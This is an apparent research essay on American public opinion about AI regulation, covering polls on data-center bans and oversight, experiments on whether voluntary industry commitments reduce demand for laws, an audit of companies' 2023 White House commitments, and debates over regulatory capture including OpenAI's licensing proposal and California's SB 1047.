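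Some support for bans therefore seems to be a response to the lack of rules, but the experiment can't show which rules mattered. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. The safeguards could include safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules and protections against extreme risks, but also retraining for workers, so a voter worried about losing a job could have switched positions without caring about AI safety. The unregulated option was also unusually harsh, since AI producers would face no additional regulation and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.

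Many objections to data centers are unrelated to AI governance. Henson (2026), in *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI*, lists higher energy costs, environmental damage, quality of life and state subsidies, although he thinks mixed feelings about AI contribute too. In *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, Global Strategy Group found voters receptive to data centers that run on wind and solar power and described their views as "deeply fluid". If clean power can also reduce opposition, the AI Policy Institute's result may partly show that people like a project better when it comes with any benefit or condition.

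Trends also suggest that views on AI regulation only partly explain opposition to data centers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI barely changed. Growing demand for regulation therefore can't explain the rise, though long-standing frustration could have turned into opposition once more people expected a data center nearby.

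Local bans may particularly appeal to people who distrust both companies and government, because residents can see whether anyone has built a data center but not whether a company tested its AI properly or an inspector looked at the results. Residents can also act on this preference. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* reports that local moratoriums are spreading and that public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of data center projects.

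The AI Policy Institute did not ask whether voters believed that anyone would enforce the safeguards. A thorough cynic should see no difference between a data center with promised safeguards and one without, and so should support the ban equally in both questions. At least 19% of voters did not reason this way. The poll results don't show how many of the 38% who chose the ban in the second question doubted the safeguards and how many objected to the noise or the electricity bill.

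### How firm are these preferences?

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tests opinions by giving people the main arguments before they decide. Experts on each side review the briefings for accuracy and balance. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one such survey of 1,202 adults, conducted from July 30 to August 7, 2025. The survey mainly concerned AI that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, rather than the most powerful general-purpose systems.

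Between 59% and 69% of participants found each argument against testing and audits convincing, including that caution would hurt innovation and that companies can respond to risks faster than government. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favor convincing. In the end, 79% wanted AI programs to pass a government test before use, and 78% wanted to let the government audit programs already in use. So for each argument against testing, at least 38% of participants found it convincing but still supported testing.

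Distrust of government came up directly when participants considered a rule requiring companies to tell the government how they trained their AI. A majority found the argument that this would be government overreach and violate companies' privacy convincing, but 74% still supported the rule. Roughly a quarter or more must therefore have found the argument convincing and supported the rule anyway.

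Support was also stable. In March 2024, 81% had favored testing, 77% audits and 72% disclosure, all within two points of the later figures. The participants came from opt-in panels, as did those in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Balanced briefings also can't reproduce a real political campaign, in which one side may have far more money and voters may hear its arguments for months.

Fathom tested preferences differently, by attaching a drawback to each. Some 86% still considered verifying AI systems important "even if it slows innovation", and 87% said the same of holding companies accountable even if that exposed them to legal liability. Most people would see both drawbacks as falling mainly on companies.

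Americans agreed less when they had to give up something they valued. They split 49% to 41% between international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental tasks) and full American control over AI. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it required the United States to give up control. Americans rated children's safety their highest priority but were split between requiring verification before launch and allowing faster release with monitoring afterward.

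People who choose a multinational partnership in a survey may therefore be imagining one that never overrules their own country. But the public doesn't always put national leadership first. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, but only 9% wanted the government to put speed first even if that meant fewer rules for safety and data security.

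### What the answers leave out

Some of the highest figures come from questions prone to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them. The AI Policy Institute found agreement of 82% to 86% with three statements about controlling AI, including one that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Support for federal oversight was lower, at 59% to 78%, when people had to choose between two approaches or read arguments on both sides. The statements also covered different policies, so acquiescence can't explain the whole gap, but the lower range is a safer guide. The same caution applies to the 86% in the Quinnipiac University Poll who supported independent safety standards.

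The AI Policy Institute says it generally paired each option with its strongest objection, but several of its best-known questions included no objection. Voters who chose between required and voluntary review read only a short description of each, and those who chose mandatory standards over a ban were not told what the standards might cost. Distrust of government seems to matter most when people have to give something up. Respondents in most of these polls did not have to, so the polls may miss much of the effect of distrust.

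Many people also know little about the choices. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, described Americans' knowledge of the technology as "broad, but not deep". Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67% had a positive impression of a plan for government-authorized expert bodies to check AI systems. Fathom promotes this plan, under which companies could choose whether to seek verification. Yet the AI Policy Institute found that only 22% preferred voluntary government review to required review. People who like the idea of independent experts may not have noticed, or may not mind, that companies could decline to use them.

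People can also have real preferences about AI rules without considering them urgent. Navigator Research found in October 2026 that 21% of Americans placed AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to address, three times the share in December 2025. By comparison, 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

### Rejecting every overseer or looking for checks

Public preferences about AI oversight fit skepticism better than cynicism about every institution. A skeptic wants someone to check what companies and officials claim, while someone cynical about every institution would reject every overseer. In the Navigator survey, 17% did reject every overseer, and some of the people who answered "none of the above" in the RAND survey probably felt the same. Far more people chose at least one overseer, and most voters preferred mandatory standards to both voluntary promises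 and a ban. In the Maryland simulation, many supported government oversight despite worrying about government overreach.

People can be cynical about particular institutions and still trust others. Someone who thinks AI companies lie about safety and politicians protect their donors could still trust scientists, and would have good reason to choose independent experts and fixed rules. This cynic would give the same answers as a skeptic in nearly all of these polls, and their answers might differ only if companies built up a good safety record.

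Independent experts can also stay popular more easily while they are hypothetical. Navigator described the experts as independent, which a cynic would doubt about a real organization. A real testing body would need money, legal authority and access to companies' systems, and would probably have to get them from the companies or the government.

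## Does disbelief in company safety promises raise demand for law?

Experiments on environmental policy only partly support the idea that people who think AI companies' safety promises are worthless will want a law instead. In those experiments, support for strict laws fell when a whole industry restrained itself. Telling people that an industry's promises were hollow made them believe the promises less, but barely increased their support for laws. Disbelief may therefore preserve demand for AI safety laws without adding much to it.

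### How promises can hold off laws

Forestalling is when a company or industry makes modest voluntary commitments in the hope that voters, activists and officials will stop asking for stricter, binding rules. Stanford political economist Neil Malhotra wrote in an article for the university's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) that companies may do more than the law requires to signal that they are solving the problem themselves and that "onerous regulations" are unnecessary.

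Self-restraint to prevent a law makes sense for a company only if a law is a real possibility. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models a contest between a company, activists who can boycott it and, in one version, a government regulator. With a regulator present, the company restrains itself to prevent regulation, and activists boycott it to make regulation more likely. Without a regulator, activists aim to make the company restrain itself, and the company would be better off if self-restraint were impossible.

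*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether forestalling works on activists, the public and government officials. The activists were 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed a petition on climate change. The other samples were 1,708 American adults and two groups of officials, 923 in 2015 and 608 in 2016, most of them in local government.

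Each person considered several of six issues: bluefin tuna, car fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides that may kill bees, plastic packaging, and wind turbines that kill birds. They first read an argument for and against a strict law and gave their opinion of it. They then imagined that companies had taken voluntary steps and gave their opinion of the law again. The steps were either "deep" or "shallow", and either all the companies or only some took them.

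*Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) gives the exact terms of the proposed laws and the company promises. For tuna, the law would ban all sales of bluefin in the United States, while companies would agree not to fish in 40% of bluefin waters (the deep commitment) or 20% (the shallow one). For cars, the law would require every new model to get at least 60 miles per gallon, while companies would promise 50 or 40. Existing rules already required an average close to 40.

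| Group | All companies, deep steps | All companies, shallow steps | Half of companies, deep or shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −1 to −3 |
| Petition signers | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 to +1 |
| Officials, 2015 | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 |

*Change in average support for a strict law, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ranges cover the first, second and third issues that each person considered.*

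The share of companies taking part mattered far more than how much each one did. Shallow steps by every company reduced support for the law several times as much as deep steps by half of them. In the second survey of officials, which tested more levels of participation, support fell by about 13 points when every company took part, 8 when 95% did, 5 when 75% did, and 3 or less when only about half did. Going from 95% to 100% made as much difference as going from about half to 95%. A law binds companies that refuse to restrain themselves, so even a few holdouts give people a reason to want one.

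The public's support also fell substantially, and again it fell more when all companies took part. Unlike activists, ordinary adults did not distinguish between deep and shallow steps. Small promises may therefore be enough to calm voters, as long as every company joins in.

Asking the same people twice does not explain the results. In 2018, Malhotra and colleagues ran two further experiments with about 2,000 people each, and the effects were about the same whether or not people had given an opinion beforehand. Low response rates are a bigger concern. Only 9% of the officials contacted for the 2015 survey completed it, and they may not be typical.

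The main limitation for AI is that the experiments measured how people react to restraint they are told is real. Participants were asked to suppose that companies had taken the steps and then to say what the government should do, so they never had to decide whether to believe the companies. Wanting a milder law is reasonable if companies have already solved part of a problem, but a cynic would doubt that they had solved any of it.

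### What happens when people stop believing

Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested how people react when someone disputes companies' promises. "Greenwashing" means exaggerating or lying about how much a company does for the environment. In late 2019, he surveyed 2,112 Swiss citizens of voting age, asking each about either shops that sell goods in disposable plastic or car importers.

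Some respondents read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read that the companies considered themselves environmental pioneers and had promised substantial results soon. A third group read the same promises followed by a critical text designed to look like a magazine article. In the version about shops, the critical text said that replacing plastic with paper made no ecological sense and that companies' green claims were often "a bold lie". Respondents had to answer a question to show that they had understood the texts.

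The accusation changed what people believed. Those who read it rated the companies' measures 0.68 points less effective on a 7-point scale than those who read the neutral text. They also agreed 0.48 points more strongly that protecting the environment was not in the companies' economic interest. This second belief is close to a cynical one, since it implies that the companies' stated purpose conflicts with their real one.

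Demand for law barely changed. Kolcava asked about mandatory public reports on environmental progress and about legislation to drastically cut the use of disposable products or of petrol and diesel cars. People who read the accusation did not differ significantly from those who read the neutral text in their support for either law. They were 0.16 points more supportive of mandatory reporting than people who read only the promises, a marginally significant difference. Judging from the margins of error, the accusation could have raised support for either law by up to about a quarter of a point. That would be about 4 points on the 0–100 scale that Malhotra and colleagues used, compared with a fall of about 11 points in how effective people thought the companies' measures were.

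One possible reason is that many people already wanted regulation. Support for legislation on plastic averaged 5.1 out of 7 among people who read the neutral text, which left limited room for it to rise. But support averaged only 3.8 for cars, and the accusation still had no significant effect. The clearest change in policy views was in support for mandatory reporting by car importers, which was 0.27 points higher among people who read the accusation than among those who read only the promises.

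The promises had also not reduced demand for law, so the accusation had little lost demand to restore. People who read only the promises thought the companies were making more effort, but they didn't think the measures were more effective, and their support for either law did not fall significantly. The results may differ from those of the American experiments because Malhotra and colleagues told people to suppose that companies had acted, while Kolcava told people what companies said about themselves.

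The effects differed somewhat by political group. Among left-leaning people and those most concerned about the environment, support for regulation fell after they read the promises, and the accusation did not raise it above the level in the neutral group. Among right-leaning people, who were already less supportive, the accusation did raise support in some comparisons. Such accusations may therefore win over some people who normally oppose regulation without changing the views of those who already favor it. These comparisons are less reliable than the main results because each uses only part of the sample.

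In the case of plastic, people who read the accusation also assigned 0.42 points more responsibility to consumers. Disbelief can make people rely on themselves instead of the government. People who don't trust shops can support a law, but they can also buy fewer packaged sandwiches. Users can likewise avoid a chatbot they don't trust, but that does not protect them if someone else uses an AI system to attack a hospital's computers.

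### Why disbelief may not be enough

In Kolcava's model, demand for a new law rises with how much people think the law would achieve (*P*) and falls with how much they think further action would cost companies (*M*). Both beliefs depend on how much people think companies are already doing (*L*), so demand is written *R*(*P*(*L*), *M*(*L*)). An accusation of greenwashing lowers *L*, which should make a law seem more useful and less costly, and so raise demand.

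This reasoning assumes that people expect the government to do better than the companies. Someone who distrusts both may think a law would be as empty as the promises, so learning that a company broke its word would do little to increase their support for one. Kolcava did not test how trust in government changed the effect, but it could matter, since doubts about the government's power to regulate seemed to lower support for slowing AI in the 2023 American survey.

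People also have to care about the problem. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll of voters, 41% of those aged 18 to 34 were concerned about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Their lower concern may explain why young adults were less keen than other voters on required government review, even though they were the most cynical about AI companies' motives. However, the evidence on cynicism comes from a separate poll, and young people differ from older people in many other ways.

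### When companies make a law more popular

Voluntary action can also increase support for regulation instead of forestalling it. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of how support for a law changes after companies adopt the practice it would require, such as sustainable forestry or selling only cage-free eggs. People might conclude that the companies are handling the problem, or they might realize that there is a problem that needs regulation.

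Dana and Nadler found that company announcements can increase support for legislation, although the effects depended on people's political views. They suggest that legislators could use companies' endorsements when informing the public about a bill. Similarly, in Kolcava's Swiss study, right-leaning people became slightly more supportive of regulation after reading only the companies' promises, but the change was not statistically significant. He speculates that these people may see a law as a minimum standard that follows once companies have acted.

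These findings may differ from those of Malhotra and colleagues because the studies asked about different kinds of laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond what companies had done, such as a ban on selling tuna after companies agreed not to fish in some waters, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what companies were already doing. When large companies sell only cage-free eggs, they show that doing so is affordable, and a law would mainly affect their competitors. An experiment could test this explanation by describing the same voluntary action to everyone and varying the strictness of the law.

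If the explanation is right, safety testing by leading AI companies could make people more willing to require testing from every company but less willing to support a licensing system or a ban on more powerful models. A company could then sincerely support a modest AI law while its voluntary testing reduced demand for a stricter one.

### Have AI companies kept their promises?

The best-known American promises date from 2023, when the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and public trust. Seven companies signed that July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so on paper the promises were not meant to replace law.

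Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company paid outsiders to test its systems for dangerous abilities or offered rewards for reporting flaws. A company scored a point if its own public documents showed it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with the other researchers.

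The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

| Promise | Companies that showed they had kept it |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
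| Share non-public safety information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Test for every type of risk listed in the commitments | 2 of 16 |
| Have a program to detect insider threats to model security | 1 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 |

*Selected results from Wang and colleagues, based on documents public by the end of 2024.*

Every company reported its model's capabilities, which also helps advertise the model. They did much worse on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. Eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17% and 23%, but only 17% fits the individual scores they describe. The 92% average for marking AI-generated images and sound means little, because half the companies made no systems that produce either and passed automatically.

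A low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish what they had done, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. The researchers also found some promises, such as "protecting children", so vague that it was hard to say what keeping them would involve. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since companies might have done the same things without them. The evidence covers only the first 17 months, ending on December 31, 2024, and companies can strengthen or drop voluntary commitments at any time, so the scores are not a guide to how companies behave now.

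Given these results, a skeptic could reasonably trust OpenAI's or Anthropic's promises more than Apple's, though none completely. A cynic would probably point out that companies most reliably kept the promise that helped them sell their products. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific and that companies publish evidence that outsiders can verify. This would help the public tell good promises from bad ones, but it could also help companies forestall a law, since people would have better reasons to believe it was unnecessary. Kolcava doubts that transparency is enough to make companies do more. He favors ambitious targets with deadlines, backed by binding rules that would take effect if companies missed the targets.

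### Can AI companies forestall a safety law?

The American experiments suggest that companies' self-restraint reduces support for regulation most when nearly every company takes part. The White House commitments covered most of the leading American developers, but not xAI, which created the Grok models, or any Chinese company. The wide range of scores also suggests that signing the commitments did not ensure that companies acted on them. If voters knew this, they would probably see the industry's self-restraint as partial, and partial restraint had little effect on support for regulation in the experiments.

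Holdouts may matter even more for AI than for fishing. If half of all fishing companies leave some waters alone, there will be more tuna than if none do. But if one AI company releases a system that can help someone make a biological weapon, its competitors' caution may not prevent the harm. People who think of AI this way should want a law at least until every company has agreed to restrain itself.

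However, researchers in the experiments told people exactly how many companies had taken part, while most voters don't know which companies have signed or what they have done since. Voters who read in a headline that leading AI companies have agreed to safety commitments might wrongly assume that all the important ones have.

The second condition is that people believe the promises, and there is little sign that they do. Weeks after the first companies signed, 82% of American voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), while 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% opposed one. Nearly three years later, AIPI found that most voters preferred required government review to voluntary review. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), few people thought the rules AI companies propose mainly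 protect the public.

These polls show that demand for law stayed high while the commitments were in place. They can't show that the commitments had no effect, because demand might have been higher without them. They also measure trust in the companies' motives, and someone can think a company is selfish but still expect it to protect its reputation by keeping a public promise.

Companies may not need the public to believe their safety promises if they can persuade officials. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary steps also reduced officials' support for strict laws. A legislator who has met an AI company's safety team may take its commitments more seriously than voters do. If few voters are asking for a law, the legislator also has less reason to dismiss those commitments. Safety promises could therefore help companies lobby against strict laws, even if the public distrusts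 both the promises and the lobbying.

### The missing experiment on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' promises reduce demand for safety laws, or whether broken promises increase it. The closest is the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, which varied whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules. It did not vary whether companies had made a promise, how many had joined or whether they had kept it.

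A better experiment would first measure people's trust in AI companies and in government, then randomly assign them to groups. One group would read nothing about promises. The others would read that every leading developer, all but one, or only half had promised to let independent experts test new models before release. Within each group that read about a promise, some people would also read that auditors had confirmed the testing, some that companies had skipped it, and the rest nothing about the companies' record. Everyone would then say how much they believed the promise and whether they supported two laws, one requiring the same testing and a stricter one allowing the government to block releases.

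The group that read about no promise is needed to tell whether disbelief creates new demand for a law or only restores demand that a promise had reduced. Suppose support for a law is 70 out of 100 in that group and 60 among people who read that companies had made a promise. Support of 70 among people who read that the promise was broken would mean that disbelief had only restored demand, while support of 80 would mean that it had also created new demand. A study that compared only people who read about kept and broken promises would find a difference in both cases.

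If answers varied as much as in Kolcava's survey, researchers would need about 1,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of a promise compared with no promise. They would need about 5,000 to test whether that effect differed by 5 points between trusting and distrustful people, and more if the two groups were unequal in size. Each additional version of the promise would also require more people.

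Researchers could also offer everyone a chance to send a message to their representative. If a broken promise made people angrier without making them more likely to write, legislators would be unlikely to notice.

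## Does public cynicism help industry capture AI regulators?

Researchers have thoroughly documented the many ways AI companies influence policy, but they have much less evidence that public cynicism makes those methods work better. Cynicism might keep citizens out of policymaking, leave agencies too weak to resist companies, or make it hard for honest regulators to win support. But suspicion can also make voters watch more closely, which usually hurts industry. Companies may gain most from cynicism when people believe that a proposed safety rule is an attempt at regulatory capture.

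### How AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society in January and February 2024. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials consider, as an important way for industry to influence policy. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence on academic research in 10, and companies' control of information in 9.

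Companies can set the agenda by offering officials a ready-made policy. Some experts worried that regulation would start from Anthropic's policy for managing the risks of its own models and the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023. Companies can also shift a debate to technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can always add to.

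Advocacy includes private meetings, dinners and panels. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Companies also decide much of what regulators know about their systems. One expert pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

The experts disagreed about how much it mattered that people move between government and industry. Some expected such moves to become more common once agencies had rules to enforce. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

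These counts show which channels experts considered important, not how often companies succeeded in influencing policy. The experts also saw a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. Most did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to shut out competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One said developers had yet to succeed commercially, a reason that no longer applies to the largest ones. The other said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

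Leach looked for industry influence in what senators said at the 2023–2024 oversight hearings. Three ideas from industry testimony recurred in their remarks: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it to protect American values. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said he didn't think a pause in development would happen. Lawmakers who believe AI can't be stopped have little reason to consider a slowdown, even if voters want one.

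But shared language doesn't show who influenced whom. Leach quotes an executive at the chipmaker Nvidia comparing AI to a genie that has left its bottle, then Senator Cory Booker making the same comparison, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. The witnesses were also more varied than Leach suggests in describing them as overwhelmingly from industry. Of the 21 listed, eight represented only technology companies. Another five had present or past ties to the industry, some of them critics such as William Saunders, who had left OpenAI.

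Industry might also capture regulators through written comments on proposed federal policies. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses sent more of these comments than any other group, but universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of equal length. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies use comments to overwhelm regulators with technical information.

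Citations are a poor measure of influence. A company may not need to cite sources if officials already treat it as the authority on its own technology. Its trade association can also supply the legal arguments, and trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses.

### Concentrated interests and quiet politics

George Stigler's theory of capture depends on who has the most at stake. Dickinson combines it with Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups with little at stake.

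Suppose, with invented numbers, that a testing rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each and be worth $10 to each of 260 million adults. The total benefit would be $2.6 billion and the total cost $1 billion, so the country should adopt the rule. But each company could profitably spend tens of millions of dollars to defeat it, while no adult has enough at stake to spend an afternoon defending it, especially when someone else might.

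Industry can lose such contests, because politicians need votes. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers. Voters paid little attention, and organized managers largely got the rules they wanted because they lobbied skillfully and legislators deferred to their expertise. Culpepper argues that business loses much of this advantage once voters care about an issue.

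Public attention sometimes comes too late to prevent harm. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes how the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling accepted meals, gifts and in some cases illegal payments from oil companies, and approved inspection reports without proper checks. The government abolished the agency only after the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers.

AI policy is getting more public attention. The share of Americans who named AI as a top issue in Navigator Research's polls tripled between December 2025 and October 2026. But few voters will ever follow an argument about how much computing power a company can use before its model must be tested. Wei and colleagues heard that industry had tried to raise such a threshold in the EU's AI Act. A public that is suspicious of AI companies in general may still leave these details to lobbyists.

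### Do cynical citizens leave policy to lobbyists?

Self-interest gives almost nobody a reason to take part in policymaking. If a rule is worth $10 to someone and their comment has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome, the expected benefit of commenting is a thousandth of a cent. Cynics, who think officials have already made a deal with industry, would expect even less, but the benefit was already too small to matter. People who comment must have other motives, such as duty or anger. Cynicism could weaken a sense of duty while making people angrier, so its overall effect on participation is hard to predict.

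Ordinary people do take part in federal AI policy. Of the 13,698 comments Tran and colleagues began with, individuals sent at least 8,327 (61%). Those 8,327 were among the 10,452 comments excluded because they were probably too short to contain much substance. Earlier research cited in the paper found that mass comment campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules, and that former environmental regulators valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Individuals may therefore lack influence over AI rules even when they participate, because few can supply what officials find useful.

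Nobody asked the commenters how much they trusted the government, so the comments can't show whether cynics were more or less likely to write. Most people never comment on a federal rule, even if they trust the government. Researchers would need to compare people who care equally about AI but differ in cynicism, and see who writes to an agency.

Suspicious citizens do not always withdraw from politics. Residents have delayed or blocked data center projects worth billions of dollars, even against some of the world's richest companies. They had a visible target and a local official to complain to. People have neither when a committee spends two years drafting a technical standard, and that is where their withdrawal would help industry most.

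### Does distrust leave agencies too weak?

An agency that can't afford its own experts has to rely on outside ones. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said some government roles have no public funding or depend on outside money. Companies can help pay for these roles, including some for staff with technical backgrounds. Voters who refuse to fund an AI agency because they expect industry to control it could therefore make industry control more likely.

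The weak point in this argument is the claim that distrust makes voters withhold the money. Hetherington's work on welfare suggests it does, but Devine's British experiments changed people's trust in government without changing how much they wanted it to spend. Neither covered a regulator's budget. Legislators may also underfund an agency for reasons unrelated to public opinion, including pressure from the companies it would regulate.

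Agencies can also be weak because they have to follow too many procedures. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Old and New Capture* argues that agencies may be ineffective even when their staff are committed to the public interest. Over three decades, Congress, presidents and courts imposed dozens of new procedural requirements on agencies, including central review of their rules and stricter scrutiny by judges. People who suspect officials of corruption or incompetence have a reason to want such checks, as do companies that would benefit from delay.

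But Moss and Carpenter list some of the same procedures, including public comment periods and central review of costs and benefits, among the existing safeguards against capture. The two views are compatible, since a check that stops a bad rule can also delay a good one. Requiring officials to disclose their meetings with lobbyists takes little time, while another round of economic analysis before every rule could take years. Moss and Carpenter also recommend training "devil's advocates" within agencies and recruiting independent experts, which both require money.

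Distrust has not led the public to reject AI institutions altogether. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted a law making the federal office that tests AI models permanent. But the question didn't cover the office's budget, and a permanent office with too few staff would still depend on companies for information.

### Can cynics recognize an honest regulator?

Officials who resist industry need allies, and public support is one possible reward for resisting. Cynicism could remove that reward, because people who assume that every regulator is corrupt will treat an honest agency no better than a captured one.

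The table gives an invented example. In each row, an agency that stays honest gains public trust only if people can tell that it is honest.

| Type of citizen | Chance of trusting an honest agency | Chance of trusting a captured agency | Trust gained by staying honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Skeptical | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Cynical | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

Given these numbers, a cynic helps an honest regulator as little as someone who believes everything does. Officials' incentive to behave well depends on how well people distinguish good conduct from bad, not on how much they trust government overall, so a public with low average trust could still provide a strong incentive.

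Real people seem to distinguish between institutions better than the cynic in the table does. Norris's surveys link trust to the quality of government in countries with a free press, and Hetherington and Rudolph found that people trust particular agencies much more than the federal government as a whole.

Even a willing public may lack the information to judge AI oversight bodies. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) cites reporting that the UK's AI safety institute often disclosed neither the results of its tests nor whether companies had acted on them. The institute gave security and intellectual property as its reasons. Wei and colleagues also heard doubts about whether private auditors of AI systems are independent enough of the companies they assess. A careful skeptic, like a cynic, would withhold trust from such bodies. Publishing more of their results would do more to build trust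 than urging people to be less cynical.

### Who accuses whom of capture?

According to New Rambler Review, Carpenter and Moss observe in their book on preventing capture that most claims of regulatory capture come without any rigorous attempt to show that industry caused the policy outcome.

A group's interests also affect whether it alleges capture. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, studied 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. She gave interest groups a common definition of capture and asked whether it applied to the process they had taken part in. Groups that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say yes. An accusation of capture is therefore weak evidence on its own. The losing groups could still be right, since the groups that lost to industry in a captured process would be the first to complain.

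Accusations of regulatory capture can also help companies. Wei and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Adler, which found that describing Boston's taxi regulation as captured helped legitimize deregulating the industry when ride-hailing companies arrived. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses its title as the name for businesses' tactic of complaining about capture to oppose regulation. The tactic needs an audience that already suspects regulators and large companies of working together, so public cynicism could make it more effective.

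### OpenAI's call for licensing

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Critics, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the investor Marc Andreessen, accused leading developers of using fear of AI to win rules that would shut out smaller competitors and freely available models.

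The accusation follows the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, named after two groups that gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists made the bans respectable, and bootleggers profited from them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. On this view, the advocates may be sincere and still help large companies restrict competition.

Licensing is the type of rule that Stigler had in mind, and its costs can burden small companies more than large ones. A $10 million license would take 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $5 billion a year, but 20% for one that spends $50 million. Metcalf, in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and that few authors have warned about it. This argument is about what powerful organizations could do with safety rules and isn't evidence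 that they have done it.

A license for only the most powerful models would not apply to most small companies, which counts against the accusation. At the same hearing, Altman said that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source developers or researchers working at a smaller scale, as Leach reports. A cynic would reply that he gave up nothing by saying this. He may have given up little by proposing the license too, since a company can get credit for supporting a strict rule that it doesn't expect Congress to pass. Many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, according to Wei and colleagues.

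The critics also had interests. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, and Meta was releasing models for others to download. Wei and colleagues include both men's statements among accusations of capture that seemed to serve the accusers. Companies on this side of the debate also had many lobbyists. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* counted thirty at Meta and reported that IBM had around ten working on AI full-time.

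### California's SB 1047

Opponents made the same argument again in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. They said it would burden startups and discourage companies from releasing open models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* states this concern more carefully. It argues that technology improves so quickly that a threshold covering only today's most advanced models will later cover many more, including those of smaller firms that might be unable to comply.

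OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which is good evidence that they didn't expect to profit from it. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported it, and Anthropic cautiously concluded that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed its costs. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, which is critical of the industry, describes the bill as a narrow measure that large parts of the industry fought anyway. The bill could still have harmed competition, because a rule can cost large companies money and hurt small ones more.

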